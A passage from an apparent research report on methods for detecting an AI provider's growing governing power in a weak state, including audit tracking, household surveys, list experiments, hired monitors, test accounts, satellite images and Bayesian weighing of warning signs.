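A government can reduce this risk by running an open model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. No foreign order can remotely switch off a copy the government already has. The French AI and Digital Council says open models are also easier to audit independently. In India, the suspension prompted calls to adopt open models and a proposal for a $5 billion annual fund for Indian AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). A weak state might not have the computers or staff to run an open model.

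After the dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for tests. It made no similar promise to other governments in that announcement. A government that can stop a service can evidently get it audited more easily than governments that only depend on it.

### Measuring resistance

An observer can record how many audit requests a provider receives, what share it grants and how many days it takes to respond. The observer should report these results separately for friendly and critical applicants.

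| Who asked | Requests | Granted | Median wait for those granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers the company funds | 8 | 7 (88%) | 20 days |
| Everyone else | 12 | 3 (25%) | 150 days |
| Total | 20 | 10 (50%) | |

The company could truthfully say that it grants half of all audit requests, even though independent researchers are much less likely to have theirs granted. The observer should also list how long unanswered requests have been waiting, because the median response time leaves them out. A request should count as only partly granted if the auditor received documents but no logs, or could not publish.

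The best way to estimate how hard it would be to leave a provider is an exit drill, in which an office works without the provider for a short time. The health ministry could have 5 of its 50 clinics work without the system for two days, keeping it on standby for emergencies. If the clinics treated 60% of their usual patients on the first day and 75% on the second, staff could partly cope and were learning quickly.

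The drill should include moving data as well as treating patients. Suppose a ministry with 2 million patients exports 10,000 records and another system can read 9,600 of them. If the same 4% failed in a full move, the new system would be unable to read the records of 80,000 patients. Drills tend to make a service look easier to replace than it is, because staff know the date and can prepare. They also provide little evidence about a shutdown lasting months.

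The observer can use the drill to estimate how many days it would take to restore each service through an existing fallback or a new supplier. This estimate matters mainly in comparison with how long people can manage without the service. If payments would take 12 days to restore and most families have enough cash and food for 3, they face a gap of 9 days. A land register that takes 40 days to restore may leave no gap, since few families need to prove ownership within that time.

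Finally, the observer should find out what happened to people who left. Suppose 30 traders closed their payment accounts last year, and 9 of them (30%) lost access to the clinic or land register within a month. In a typical month, the company suspends 15 of the 3,000 traders who stay, or 0.5%. The traders who left may have differed in other ways (some may have left because the company was already investigating them), but a gap this large needs an explanation. Threats are also a warning sign, even if the company never carries them out, because they may be why so few traders leave.

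### Obstruction and legitimate reasons

A provider obstructs exit when it does something that makes leaving harder without improving the service. The ban on competing products in Kenya's health contract may be an example, although the consortium could argue that the ban protects an investment that others would copy. Difficulty in leaving is not by itself a sign that a provider wants power. Nurses, for example, need retraining after any change of system, and the better they know the old one, the more they have to relearn.

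An observer can compare how the provider treats clients who are joining with how it treats those who are leaving. If it imported a ministry's records in a week but says that exporting them will take a year, technical difficulty is probably not the whole reason. The observer should also check whether leaving has become harder over time. A penalty for leaving in the first contract may be an ordinary way to recover the cost of installation, but one the provider added after the ministry dismissed its own clerks is more suspicious.

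Providers often object to audits on grounds of security or privacy, sometimes with good reason. Triage logs record people's illnesses, and a detailed description of a payment system could help a thief. An honest provider can usually offer a safer way to do the audit. It might remove patients' names, let the auditor read the logs in a secure room, or accept an auditor vetted by a regulator, as the EU's rules on internal data require. A provider that rejects every such offer, or that shares the same logs with an advertiser, is probably not refusing the audit to protect patients.

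Meeting an objection can also help show whether it was sincere. The US government gave national security as its reason for the June order. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the order was excessive. Birchall reports that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic itself, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". But the government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique in Amazon's report, as one would expect if the security concern was at least partly real. Similarly, if the company in the district refuses an audit to protect patients' names, the auditor can agree to work without names and see whether the company opens the logs or finds another objection.

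## How outside observers could collect the evidence

If the company keeps objecting to an audit, outside observers must work without its logs. In a weak state, they will find few substitutes. The last census may be twenty years old, the road to the district may be unsafe, and the official who compiles the local figures may want a job with the company. Every method of collecting evidence has serious faults under these conditions, but the faults differ, so observers can use one method to check another.

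| Method | What it can show | Main cost | How it fails | Signs it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | What people do and fear, including non-users | Travel, training, supervision | Frightened respondents, old lists of households, invented interviews | Rules, fees, disputes |
| Phone survey | Changes from month to month | Little per interview | Misses people without phones; others may be listening | Displacement, rules, fees |
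| Hired local monitors | Prices, posted notices, whether a clinic is open | A fee for each visit, plus checks | Invented visits, local pressure | Displacement, fees |
| Test accounts | How the system treats customers who differ in one respect | Staff time, legal advice | The provider may spot them | Rules, exit |
| Contract and budget records | Who pays whom, and on what terms | Staff time | Missing or secret pages | Displacement, fees, officials, exit |
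| Satellite images | Whether people planted a field | A skilled analyst | Clouds; no evidence of motive | Rules, disputes |
| Internet measurement | Outages and blocked rivals | Volunteers and equipment | A broken site can look like a blocked one | Displacement, exit |
| Interviews and leaks | Favours, threats and plans | Verification, protection of sources | Grudges, forgeries, selective release | Officials, audit |

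### What Latin Americans reported about gang rule

Research on gangs provides the best model for a survey. *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) used the 2020 wave of Latinobarómetro, an opinion survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Interviewers asked whether organised crime, armed groups, drug gangs or other gangs were present in the respondent's municipality or neighbourhood. They then asked those who said yes what these groups did there. The possible answers were that they controlled robberies and improved security, imposed order, extorted people or businesses, used violence, or did something else.

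The researchers counted people as living with criminal governance if their answers included security or order. Across the 18 countries, 14% of respondents met this definition, with national figures from 5% to 26%. If the samples represent their countries, about 77 to 101 million people live with criminal governance. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match census data, the estimate fell to 67 to 90 million.

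The question covered the municipality as well as the neighbourhood, so these figures could be too high if people in quiet suburbs were reporting a gang on the other side of town. Uribe and colleagues cannot rule this out, but a 2023 phone survey in Colombia suggests that it was not the main problem. That survey asked only about the respondent's neighbourhood and offered a longer list of activities. It found that 15% of respondents lived with the same basic kinds of governance, compared with 9% of Colombians in Latinobarómetro.

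False negatives, people who live with gang rule but do not report it, are probably more common than false positives. Interviewers struggle to enter the areas that gangs control most tightly, as the survey team in El Salvador reported. Respondents who denied that gangs were present were never asked about governing, and the list of gang activities left out common ones such as settling disputes. In Central America and the Dominican Republic, nobody chose more than one activity, so people there apparently thought they could pick only one. Someone who chose "violence" would then have gone uncounted even if the same gang also kept order. Few people would invent a gang that prevents crime, even though people often exaggerate crime itself, and many would find it awkward to admit that a gang prevents crime where they live.

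The survey records almost nothing about how much the gangs govern. It counts a small gang that bans robbery around its one drug corner the same as a heavily armed gang that runs a shantytown.

The Colombian survey also asked people directly whether they had to submit to the rules or controls of a criminal group, and 14% said yes. This question separates people who must obey a gang from people who are only affected by its rules. For example, a gang may forbid theft in a richer area next to its own so that the police stay away. The rule affects residents of that area, although the gang may demand nothing of them.

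### Questions about an AI provider

A survey in the hypothetical district could adapt these questions as follows.

1. In this neighbourhood, does the company or its system do any of these things: decide who may farm a field, settle quarrels between neighbours, punish people, or collect a charge on sales?
2. Do you yourself have to follow any rule that the company or its system made?
3. What is the rule, and what would happen if you broke it?
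4. Who made it: the company, the government or someone else?
5. Do you have an account with the company?

The first question measures whether the company has rules where people live, and the second measures whether people are subject to those rules. The planting rule, for example, applies to a farmer but not to a shopkeeper with no land. Uribe and colleagues recommend asking both questions because each can mislead. Many people who report rules in their neighbourhood are not subject to them, while the second question can miss people who would never break a rule and so do not feel that anyone has imposed it on them.

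Interviewers should ask everyone all five questions, with the one about accounts last. If they first asked who used the company's services and dropped everyone else, they would lose the people whose obedience matters most. Suppose 120 of 600 respondents (20%) report that the company makes rules locally, 48 (8%) say they must follow one, and 18 of those 48 have no account. Those 18 are only 3% of the sample, but they obey the company even though they never chose it.

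False positives are a bigger risk here than in the gang survey, because anyone who has accepted terms of use could truthfully say that the company makes rules, while few people would report a gang that keeps order where none exists. Researchers can use respondents' descriptions of the rule and the penalty to exclude answers about passwords and stolen phones. Some people will also confuse the company with the ministry whose land register it runs. Uribe and colleagues suspect a similar confusion in Venezuela, where the main criminal groups have close ties to the government and people may not be able to tell them apart.

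Questions about fees need particularly careful wording. In the Latin American data, 74% of people who reported at least two kinds of gang activity paired extortion with violence, but only 30% paired extortion with governance, even though many gangs that keep order also charge for it. In El Salvador, some people who regularly pay a gang call the payment "rent", not extortion. Traders in the district may not think of the company's 3% as a tax or even a fee, so interviewers have to learn what traders call it.

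*Measuring organised crime*, a 2022 guide by Blattman, Lessing and colleagues based on their work in Colombia, Brazil and Liberia, recommends long pilots to find such words. The researchers found that more people conceal gang rule if the survey opens with it, so they begin with easier subjects. Before asking about extortion in Medellín, their interviewers mention that gangs in many neighbourhoods charge security fees, so that respondents know they aren't revealing a secret.

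In their guide, Blattman and colleagues are wary of survey companies, which have a business to run and cut corners when they fall behind. They hire independent supervisors to watch the training and interviews, and recommend revisiting some households to check for invented answers. They also warn that a survey company's list of households may omit informal settlements. In the district, the AI provider's customer list could conveniently replace the old census, but it would leave out everyone without an account.

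Phone interviews are cheaper than in-person ones and require no road travel, but the interviewer can't tell who else is in the room, so questions that people can answer with yes, no or a number are safer. Neither kind of survey can reliably measure the company's hold over officials, because officials are few and have strong reasons to lie.

Reported obedience may fall even as gangs grow stronger, because under-reporting may be worst where gangs are strongest. Observers should therefore publish the refusal rate alongside the answers. If reports of the planting rule fall from 20% to 12% while refusals rise from 5% to 25%, people may have become more afraid to talk.

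### List experiments

A list experiment lets people report something sensitive without revealing their own answer. Researchers randomly divide the sample into two groups. People in one group hear four harmless statements, such as "I bought seed this year" and "I visited the provincial capital", and say how many are true of them, but not which. The other group does the same with a fifth statement added, "I left a field unplanted because the company's system told me to."

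Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. If the first group's average is 1.90 and the second's is 2.04, the difference of 0.14 suggests that 14% of people obeyed the system. Neither the interviewer nor anyone who seizes the forms learns who they are.

This privacy comes at a high price in precision. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the answers in each have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% margin of error is

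1.96 × √(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. If the same 2,000 people had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/2,000) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 points. The list experiment can therefore only place the true figure between about 5% and 23%. To match the direct question it would need roughly 33 times as many people, or 66,000, which is more than the company has users in the district.

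A list experiment is worthwhile only if a large share of people are hiding the truth. If 35% of people obeyed the system and 10% admitted it when asked directly, an experiment of this size would very probably reveal the gap. If 14% obeyed and 7% admitted it, the experiment would probably miss the gap, even though half of those who obeyed had lied.

Choosing harmless statements that are seldom true of the same person can improve the precision somewhat, because most people's totals will be similar. A standard deviation of 0.7 would reduce the margin to about 6 points. Choosing statements this way would also protect more people, because fewer would have to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them. The method is a poor fit for phone surveys, since people have to remember the whole list while they count.

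### Hired monitors

Observers who cannot travel to the district could hire someone who can. Aid agencies call this third-party monitoring and use it heavily in places their own staff cannot enter. *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016) examines the practice in Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria. It draws on 59 interviews with aid agencies, donors and monitoring organisations in Afghanistan and Turkey, where many agencies working in Syria were based. Its evidence on Somalia comes mainly from documents.

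In Afghanistan, most agencies rated the credibility of the monitors' data between 5 and 7 out of 10. Almost all had often found irregularities, including data from places the monitors had not visited. Staff working on Syria gave an average score of 7. They trusted the monitors to count deliveries but trusted their interviews and sampling less. These scores are impressions, because nobody systematically compared the monitors' reports with the facts.

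Organisations that wanted monitoring contracts exaggerated how many places they could reach. One interviewee discovered that some partners were afraid to enter areas controlled by the Taliban or Islamic State. The people with the best access often depended on local networks, and there were signs that they reported less wrongdoing because they feared for their safety or future access. One group in Syria found that its monitors had grown too close to the bakery owners whose flour supplies they were checking.

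Monitoring was also expensive and slow to set up. Estimates of the cost of one visit by an Afghan monitor ranged from $2,000 to $4,000. Agencies needed two to four months to sign a contract, and one needed about a year to build a system that made good use of the data.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, ran one of the larger monitoring systems. At its peak in mid-2012, the system had 143 monitors in Afghanistan and a budget of $2.5 million a year, or about $17,500 per monitor. WFP staff helped hire and train the monitors, and made random checks to confirm that they had visited the sites. If a tenth of the monitors' reports are invented, checking just 20 at random gives an 88% chance of catching at least one.

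Evaluators disagree about whether monitoring aid is worth the trouble. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, in *Third Party Monitoring in Volatile Environments*, credits thousands of site visits in Afghanistan with helping to pinpoint problems, mostly in construction quality. The Sana'a Center's *When Aid Goes Awry*, a study of aid to Yemen, judges that hired monitoring is not "a perfect, or even a good, solution", partly because many monitors are inexperienced. It also finds that neither hired monitors nor telephone hotlines had stopped people from diverting aid. Yet the World Food Programme's own evaluation of its work in Yemen from 2019 to 2024 concluded that the agency had used monitoring data effectively to make decisions. These findings are compatible, since a monitor can discover a theft without being able to prevent it, and outside observers of an AI provider mainly need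 to detect problems.

Observers in the district should keep a dated list of everything their monitors find and who is following it up, so that problems are not left unresolved after they are found. The inspector general of USAID, the American aid agency, reported that monitors of energy equipment in Ukraine had identified problems with inventories and transfer documents (USAID OIG, 2025). Some remained unresolved, and the inspector general blamed the lack of a central system for tracking them.

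The monitors should also have simple tasks. They could record what a money agent charges, whether the independent nurse is at work, or whether a suspended user can open the appeal form. A visitor would find it much harder to judge whether a farmer is afraid. A monitor who lives in the district is vulnerable to pressure from the company, which may hold her land record and process her wages. Monitors from a neighbouring district would be less exposed, though people may tell them less.

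A hotline costs less than sending monitors, but the number of calls is a poor measure of conditions. Loop, a community feedback line in Somalia, had to limit calls temporarily after reports rose by 200% in late 2025. Anyone who looked only at the later drop in calls might have concluded that conditions were improving.

### Tests, records and images

Observers can use test accounts to see how the system treats people without asking anyone to describe it. They open pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as whether the user has a land dispute, and make the same payments from each. Suppose the company blocks both accounts or neither in 40 of 50 pairs. In nine of the other ten pairs, it blocks only the account with the dispute, and in the remaining pair it blocks only the account without one. If disputes made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time.

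Such tests are harder to run where the company demands proof of identity, because using false documents would break the law. Volunteers can use their real names, but their results are harder to compare because no two volunteers are exactly alike. The company may also notice the tests and treat the accounts unusually well. Above all, a test must not hurt anyone. A false claim to a real field could stop a family from planting it, so test accounts should claim only land whose owners have agreed to take part.

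Contracts and budgets are cheap to study if observers can obtain them. They can show the penalty for ending a contract early, who keeps a fee, and when a ministry cut a land clerk's post. If the ministry's copy is missing, the donor may have another, and the company may have to file accounts in its home country. Donor records can also be incomplete. USAID's Office of Inspector General found that USAID had no complete internal database of the organisations to which its partners passed funds, and that partners sometimes left names out for safety.

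An observer can also get a very different picture of a problem depending on which office they ask. From October 2019 to June 2024, WFP reported 519 cases of possible misconduct to USAID but only 29 directly to the inspector general, whom its agreements required it to inform.

Satellite images are useful in the district because the effects of the company's planting rule are visible from above. Free images at ten-metre resolution show whether a field has a growing crop or bare soil, except in the smallest fields. Observers could get a list of disputed fields from the magistrate's files or the village elders and compare those fields with undisputed ones nearby.

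| Share of fields left bare | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 disputed fields | 30% | 75% | Up 45 points |
| 200 undisputed fields | 20% | 25% | Up 5 points |

In this invented example, drought or high seed prices might explain the 5-point rise among undisputed fields. The other 40 points among disputed fields, or 80 fields, are probably related to the dispute. The images cannot show whether the families obeyed the company, the magistrate or a cousin who threatened them, so an interviewer has to ask. Cloud can also hide the fields during the rainy season, when crops are growing.

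Internet measurement can help detect whether a provider is blocking websites. Volunteers install software that regularly tries to reach a list of sites and records which attempts fail. If a rival payment site fails in 45 of 50 attempts on the provider's network but only 3 of 50 on another network at the same time, the site itself is working, and the provider may be blocking it or may have a faulty connection. The same tests can record how long an outage lasts and help identify where the provider's servers are. They do not reveal what happens inside the provider's app, and the software may put volunteers at risk. According to SAVE's *Monitoring aid in insecure environments* (2016), armed groups often associate monitoring technology with spyware and restrict it.

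### Interviews and leaks

A leak like the Uber Files can expose officials' private dealings, but observers cannot plan for one. A leaker also chooses what to release. A genuine message can mislead if the reply is missing, so observers should look for the rest of the exchange and ask the participants for their account.

Observers could usefully interview former employees, money agents who closed their businesses and officials who refused the company something. Each may have a grudge, but they are unlikely to share the same one. Current employees and partners are biased in the company's favour. *A Broken Aid System* (2025), a report by the American inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction (SIGAR), describes aid organisations that concealed the Taliban's interference because they feared losing their funds. One Afghan aid official complained to the leaders of an international organisation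 that its field office let the Taliban interfere in hiring, and they denied there was a problem.

SIGAR spoke with almost 90 people, most of whom wanted to remain anonymous. Anonymous testimony is harder for readers to check, and it can include striking numbers with little evidence to support them. For example, one partner organisation guessed that only 30% to 40% of donors' money reached Afghans. A claim is stronger if two people who do not know each other make it independently, and stronger still if a contract or bank record supports it.

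Some of these people took grave risks. One source, who worked for an Afghan aid group, had documented food deliveries to Taliban training camps. The Taliban captured him, he escaped, and he told SIGAR his story while on the run. SIGAR later heard that the Taliban had caught and killed him, but could not confirm it. Informants in the district face less danger, but the company could still suspend them from all its services.

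### When the provider carries the survey

Observers in the district may have to use the company's services to study it. Suppose the company also runs the mobile network, and 5% of the 10,000 adults in one area have suspended accounts. A phone survey reaches 60% of the other adults but only 20% of the suspended ones, who can't easily buy credit. The respondents would be 5,700 adults with active accounts and 100 with suspended ones, so only 1.7% would be suspended. The survey would understate suspensions by about two-thirds even if the company never interfered with a call.

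If researchers pay respondents through the company's system, the company receives a list of everyone who talked to them. They could give soap or school books instead. If they have to use the system, they could also pay some randomly chosen households that did not take part, so that a payment would no longer prove that someone had answered.

Translation needs the most care. If the company's AI system translates the interviews, the company may be able to read them. Researchers could avoid this by running an open model on their own computer, though it may handle a local language badly. A translation error could also distort what the survey is trying to measure, for example by turning "the system ordered me to leave the field" into "the system advised me to leave the field". A bilingual person outside the company should retranslate 50 randomly chosen interviews and compare the versions.

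People may keep quiet because they think the company is listening. To estimate this effect, researchers could choose at random who answers by phone and who answers in person on paper. Suppose 8% of those on the phone and 20% of those in person say that they must follow a company rule. Some of this 12-point gap may arise because people talk more freely face to face, so the researchers should repeat the comparison in a district where another company carries the calls. If the gap there is only 3 points, fear of the company is the more likely explanation for most of the remaining 9 points.

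Aid agencies in Afghanistan have faced a more severe form of this dependence because they could not work without the Taliban's consent. In a sample of four awards and four subawards, USAID OIG (2025) found that aid organisations had given information to Taliban representatives, who could use the contact to exert control. USAID had a third-party monitor that reported every month, but dealing with the Taliban was still necessary. In Yemen, WFP hired a contractor to collect food data in Houthi-held areas, and people involved told the Sana'a Center they had serious concerns about interference. Using a contractor can keep an agency's staff out of danger, but the contractor still works under the same local rulers.

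### What only the provider can see

The provider holds the best data, because it has a record of what people asked its system. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used such records to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. An AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A more capable model then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". The researchers grouped summaries of similar conversations, which let them study patterns without publishing anyone's messages.

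Two of the scales closely match the dependence and deference that could help a provider govern. "Reliance and dependency" covers people who struggle to function without the assistant, and "authority projection" covers those who place its judgement above their own. At the severe end, some users called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. One group consulted it about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first.

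Severe cases were rare. The most common serious risk, that a conversation would distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Rates were higher when moderate cases were included, and they varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of conversation | Share with a moderate or severe risk |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Health and wellness | About 5% |
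| Software development | Below 1% |

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users rated the risky ones more favorably than average. The share of risky conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed.

Outsiders could not have produced these figures. At a rate of 0.076%, the full sample would contain about 1,140 conversations with a severe risk to someone's view of reality, while 1,000 conversations donated by volunteers would contain fewer than one on average. Volunteers would probably also hold back the most embarrassing conversations. The researchers published the instructions they gave the rating model, so outsiders can apply the same scales to donated conversations. They cannot repeat the measurement or check how Anthropic drew its sample.

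Even the provider could see only part of what happened. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person over several months or find out what most people did afterwards. They found signs of actual harm in a very small share of conversations, but regard these figures as lower bounds because few people return to tell the assistant that they regret its advice. The model's ratings were also imperfect. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. In some of the conversations that the model flagged for authority projection, the user had ordered the assistant to call him "Master".

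The study is evidence of influence, not of governing authority, because people who surrender their judgement to Claude have chosen to use it, and it cannot punish a neighbour who hasn't. In the district, the company could use the same method to count how many farmers ask the system whether they may plant and how many mention a fear of suspension, and observers could ask for both counts each quarter. If the company reports that almost nobody is afraid while a fifth of households tell interviewers that they are, people may be hiding their fear from the system, or the company may be hiding it from the public.

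### A quarterly plan

A small team could not use every method fully, but the plan below would let it follow one district without relying on the company's cooperation.

| Method | Work each quarter |
|---|---|
| Household survey | 600 adults in randomly chosen villages, with the same core questions each time |
| Hired monitors | 8 visits to clinics, markets and offices |
| Test accounts | 20 pairs, if a lawyer approves |
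| Records | New contracts, budgets and staff lists |
| Satellite images | 400 fields, in the growing season only |
| Internet measurement | Daily automatic tests from five places |
| Interviews | 15 people, including former staff and traders who left |

At the Afghan prices, the monitors would cost $16,000 to $32,000 a quarter. With 600 honest answers and a true share of 14%, the survey's margin of error would be about 2.8 points, so a change of less than about 4 points from one quarter to the next could easily be due to chance. Combining four quarters of answers would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points. Both margins would be wider in practice, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

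The team should spend most of the first quarter finding local partners and testing questions, which Blattman and colleagues describe as slow work that researchers cannot safely rush. The survey should include the legal-needs questions, so that disputes do not require a separate study. Once a year, the team should also survey a similar district that the company has not entered. If money runs short, the team should keep the household survey, because it reaches people who never chose the company, and the interviews, because they reach officials whose dealings with the company leave no public record.

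### Protecting the people who answer

Before any interview, the team has to find out whether it is safe to ask questions. Blattman and colleagues consider Bogotá fairly safe for such research and Medellín workable despite its strong gangs, but they consider questions about gangs hazardous in El Salvador and much of Mexico. They advise researchers to consult local journalists and scholars first, and to avoid a neighbourhood just after a burst of violence or during a police operation. In the district, a comparable time to avoid might be a week in which the company has suspended several families.

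Interviewers meet people in private, avoid collecting names whenever possible, and explain that anyone may skip a question, inspect the notes or end the interview. In the district, they should also leave their phones outside if the company's app is installed. They should not store completed forms in a cloud account that the company or its suppliers run.

Some precautions against false data can endanger respondents. A photograph stamped with its location proves that a monitor visited a house, but it also reveals which house to anyone who obtains it. The team could require such photographs at markets and clinics, but check home interviews by sending a supervisor back to the house. Even offices responsible for safety can release sensitive information by accident. USAID OIG reports that a USAID security office for Afghanistan did so when it published information about an aid organisation's use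 of an armoured vehicle.

Published results can identify people without naming them. If a report states that one family in a village of forty defied a ruling over a field, everyone there will know which family it was. The team should combine villages until each figure covers at least ten such cases, and delay publication if the timing would expose a source.

Monitors also need protection. Only one of the agencies that Sagmeister and colleagues consulted had formally accepted responsibility for the safety of monitoring missions, although interviewees openly acknowledged that hiring monitors transferred the danger to those monitors. The team should agree in advance to pay the living costs of any monitor or respondent whom the company suspends after an interview. If a suspension happens, the team should stop interviewing until it knows whether the interview was the reason.

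## Weighing the signs together

After a year of surveys, visits and interviews, the team studying the district might have some evidence of all six signs. No single sign would settle whether the company was governing, because a supplier that is merely popular can also outcompete its rivals, charge a percentage, suspend fraudsters, run a complaints desk, train officials and guard its patients' records. The team has to combine the signs, and different methods can give different verdicts on the same evidence.

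### Scores, combinations and probabilities

The simplest method is to add up points. The team could give each sign 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong, for a maximum of 12. Anyone can check the arithmetic and compare the total with last year's. But a total hides which signs produced it. A monopolist would score 6 for having no rivals (2), charging a fee nobody can avoid (2) and being expensive to leave (2). A company would also score 6 if non-users obeyed its rules (2) and its verdicts (2), a few officials owed it favours (1) and it had delayed an audit (1), though it would be much closer to governing.

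A stricter method is to issue a warning only when certain signs appear together. Weber's definition of authority suggests one such pair: people follow a rule that applies outside the service, and they have no practical way to escape the penalty for breaking it. Requiring both signs produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 providers are gaining governing authority. Suppose also that each sign appears in 60% of those 200 and in 20% of the other 9,800, and that the signs occur independently within each group.

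| When the team warns | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is present | 168 | 3,528 | 5% |
| One chosen sign is present | 120 | 1,960 | 6% |
| Both signs are present | 72 | 392 | 16% |

The team could also make the mistake of requiring signs that a provider has displaced the state. It would then miss any provider that governs alongside a working state, as the gangs in Medellín do.

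The third method is to start with a probability and update it as evidence arrives. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears among providers gaining authority than among those that are not. In the example above, the ratio is 60% ÷ 20% = 3. The team converts its starting probability into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 0.020. One sign with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.061, which is a probability of about 6% (0.061 / 1.061). The table continues the calculation, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured the starting probability or the ratios for AI providers.

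| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 2% |
| Two independent signs | 3² = 9 | About 16% |
| Six independent signs | 3⁶ = 729 | About 94% |
| Six signs that merely repeat one another | 3 | About 6% |

Signs the team looked for but did not find should lower the probability. If a sign is missing from 40% of the providers gaining authority and 80% of the rest, its absence halves the odds. Three independent signs present and three absent would multiply the odds by 27 ÷ 8, or about 3.4, which again gives a probability of about 6%. A sign that nobody could check leaves the odds unchanged.

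### When six signs are really one

The same six signs can indicate a probability of 94% or 6%, depending on how closely they are related, which matters more than how many there are. Signs provide overlapping evidence when they share a cause other than governing. For example, a company without rivals will have displaced other suppliers, can charge what it likes and is hard to leave. If the team counted these as three separate signs, it would be counting the same monopoly three times.

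To avoid this, the team should ask how much a sign adds once the others are known. Suppose 20 of 100 ordinary suppliers charge a fee that people cannot avoid, and 18 of those 20 are also costly to leave. Even if all the providers that charge such a fee and are gaining authority are costly to leave, the exit cost would have a likelihood ratio of only 100% ÷ 90%, or about 1.1, once the fee is known. It would therefore add almost no evidence.

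The signs are more likely to overlap partly than to overlap completely or not at all. If displacement, fees and exit costs all result from a lack of rivals, and rules, verdicts and officials' loyalty all result from a second cause, the six signs count as two and the probability is about 16%. The team would therefore learn more from one sign with a new cause than from more signs of the same monopoly.

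Evidence for several signs may also come from a single source. If one former employee described the fees, the verdicts and the favours to officials, a grudge could explain all three accounts. Agreement between organisations has the same weakness. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that the systems' lists of the highest-risk countries overlapped considerably, which could mean that the systems are right or that they rely on similar information.

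The starting probability matters too. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, warns forecasters against comparing a tense situation with all the calm ones. Two countries picked at random almost never fight, but 17% of international crises since 1945 have reached full-scale war. Similarly, the right comparison for the company in the district may be other sole suppliers of several vital services, not every company that sells AI. If 10% of those sole suppliers went on to govern, two independent signs would raise the probability to 50% instead of 16%. But the team could not then count the lack of rivals as a sign, because the 10% would already account for it.

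### The record of early-warning models

Researchers who forecast wars and state failures face the same problem with far more data. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes one of the best-known models, which predicts civil wars, sudden collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead. It uses four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. More complex models did not predict substantially better.

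To test it, the researchers ranked countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only information from before that year. The fifth of countries ranked highest included 18 of the 21 that went on to have a crisis. But the same group contained 233 cases in which no crisis began, so only 18 of 251 warnings, about 7%, were right.

The model flagged 86% of the cases that led to crises and 19% of those that did not, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. A warning from a model built on decades of data is therefore not much stronger than one of the invented signs. The model was still useful, because only 3 of the 995 cases outside the top fifth led to a crisis. Some of the false alarms may also have been early warnings, since the researchers estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth would have a crisis within five years.

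Warnings of rare crises are mostly false alarms. A civil war begins within the year in about 2% of cases, and Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, calculate that catching 90% of them would mean issuing about 12 warnings for each correct one. Such a warning is about 4.5 times as likely when a war follows as when none does. Warnings of the same quality would be right much more often for a common event. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests forecasts of whether fighting will escalate in five countries already at war. Fighting escalated in 21% of its cases, and at that rate more than half of the warnings would be right.

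Models also tend to do worse after publication. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the accuracy of Goldstone and colleagues' model peaked in the decade they had used to test it and was relatively poor afterwards. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used a leading explanation of civil wars to predict wars in the ten years after its data ended. About 95% of the predicted wars did not happen, although the explanation was never meant for forecasting.

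Predicting whether an AI provider will become a ruler is especially hard because there is no history of providers doing so. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, predicted conflict using countries' records of violence and topics from more than 4 million newspaper articles. They measured how often a case that led to conflict received a higher risk score than one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Their model scored 0.92 overall but 0.79 in countries without a conflict death for ten years. In those countries, past violence alone scored 0.53, so nearly all the useful information came from the newspapers. An observer of an AI provider likewise needs current reports from the district.

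By contrast, predicting where conflict will be present is easier because many wars continue. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* correctly identified 79% of the countries in conflict seven to nine years ahead, with a false positive rate of 8.5%.

Local forecasts face the same trade-off. *Predicting Local Violence* (Blair, Blattman and Hartman, 2014) made forecasts for 242 communities in Liberia before collecting data on what happened. The forecasts predicted up to 88% of the violence, but their overall accuracy was only 33% to 50%.

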